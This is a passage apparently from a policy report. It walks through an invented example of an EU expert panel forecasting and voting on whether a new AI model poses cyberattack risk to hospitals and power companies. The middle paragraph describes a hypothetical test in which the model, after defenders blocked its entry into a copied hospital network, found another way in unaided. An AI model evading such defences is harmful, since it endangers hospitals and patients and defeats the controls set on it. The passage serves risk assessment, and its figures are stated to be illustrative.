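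The estimates, votes and test results in this example are invented. A panel member worries that a newly released model could help criminals hack hospitals and power companies. The panel asks, "If the AI Office takes no measures, will this model contribute to a cyberattack that costs at least €100 million in the EU within 12 months?"

1. Fifteen members who know the subject read the same evidence and explain the question in their own words. They have already answered ten test questions, and only the Joint Research Centre knows their scores.
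2. Each sends a sealed estimate with a range and reasons.
3. They discuss the question in three separate groups of five. A chair who gives no estimate runs each discussion, and each member then privately estimates again.
4. The secretariat circulates all three groups' reasons without names, and the 15 members give a final estimate.
5. The Joint Research Centre works out the weighted figure.
6. All 60 members receive the results and vote by sealed ballot.
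7. Members who disagree with the outcome have three days to write a minority report.

The table shows the estimates, sorted from lowest to highest within each group.

| | First estimates (%) | After group discussion (%) | Final estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Group B | 3, 4, 5, 8, 30 | 10, 12, 15, 18, 30 | 8, 12, 15, 15, 30 |
| Group C | 2, 4, 5, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 8 |
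| Average of all 15 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

One member of group B started at 30%. She had run a test in which the model, after defenders blocked its way into a copy of a hospital network, found another way in without help. None of the others had heard about the test. After she told her group, their estimates moved a long way towards hers, while those of groups A and C barely changed. When the secretariat circulated her reason, most members of group A raised their estimates, but group C was less impressed because the copied network had weaker defences than most hospitals. If all 15 had met together and a well-known member had opened by saying 4%, she might have decided that her test was a fluke.

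The AI Office would receive the following summary.

| What the AI Office receives | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Weighted figure (average of the five best-calibrated members) | 6% |
| Weighted figure if the secretariat leaves out any one test question | 5% to 9% |
| Equal-weight average of all 15 | 10% |
| Median | 8% |
| Middle half of the estimates | 6% to 12% |
| Lowest and highest | 3% and 30% |
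| Equal-weight average if the developer fixes the weakness | 4% |
| Vote of the full panel | 34 for an alert, 22 against, 4 not voting |

It would also receive the dissenters' reasons:

- The member at 30% describes her test. She expects at least one security company to report criminals using the same method by next spring.
- The member at 3% writes that criminals already get into hospitals with stolen passwords, so they don't need the model. He expects no more large attacks in the next six months than in the last six.
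- Nine of the 22 who voted against an alert sign a minority report. They accept the 10% figure, but think an alert would duplicate an inquiry that the AI Office has already opened.

Some members would vote differently depending on whether they used the weighted or unweighted figure. A member with a threshold of 9%, as in the earlier example, would vote yes at 10% and no at 6%. The summary doesn't settle which figure is right, and ten test questions can't. But the AI Office can see from the reasons what to check. It can rerun the hospital test with stronger defences, which would take days, and the result would lead either group B or group C to change its estimate.

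The procedure might take the members two weeks, and the AI Office then has two more to process the alert. In an emergency the panel could skip the separate groups, go from sealed estimates to a shared list of reasons, and vote within a couple of days. Pay is a more awkward problem, because the regulation provides it only for rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Most of the 15 members would therefore do this work without pay, and all of them would if the panel had started the alert itself.

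A year later, the secretariat may be unable to score the main question. If the AI Office has made the developer fix the weakness, nobody will know what would have happened otherwise. The secretariat can still score the smaller predictions about criminals' methods and the number of attacks, and those scores would go into the next set of weights.
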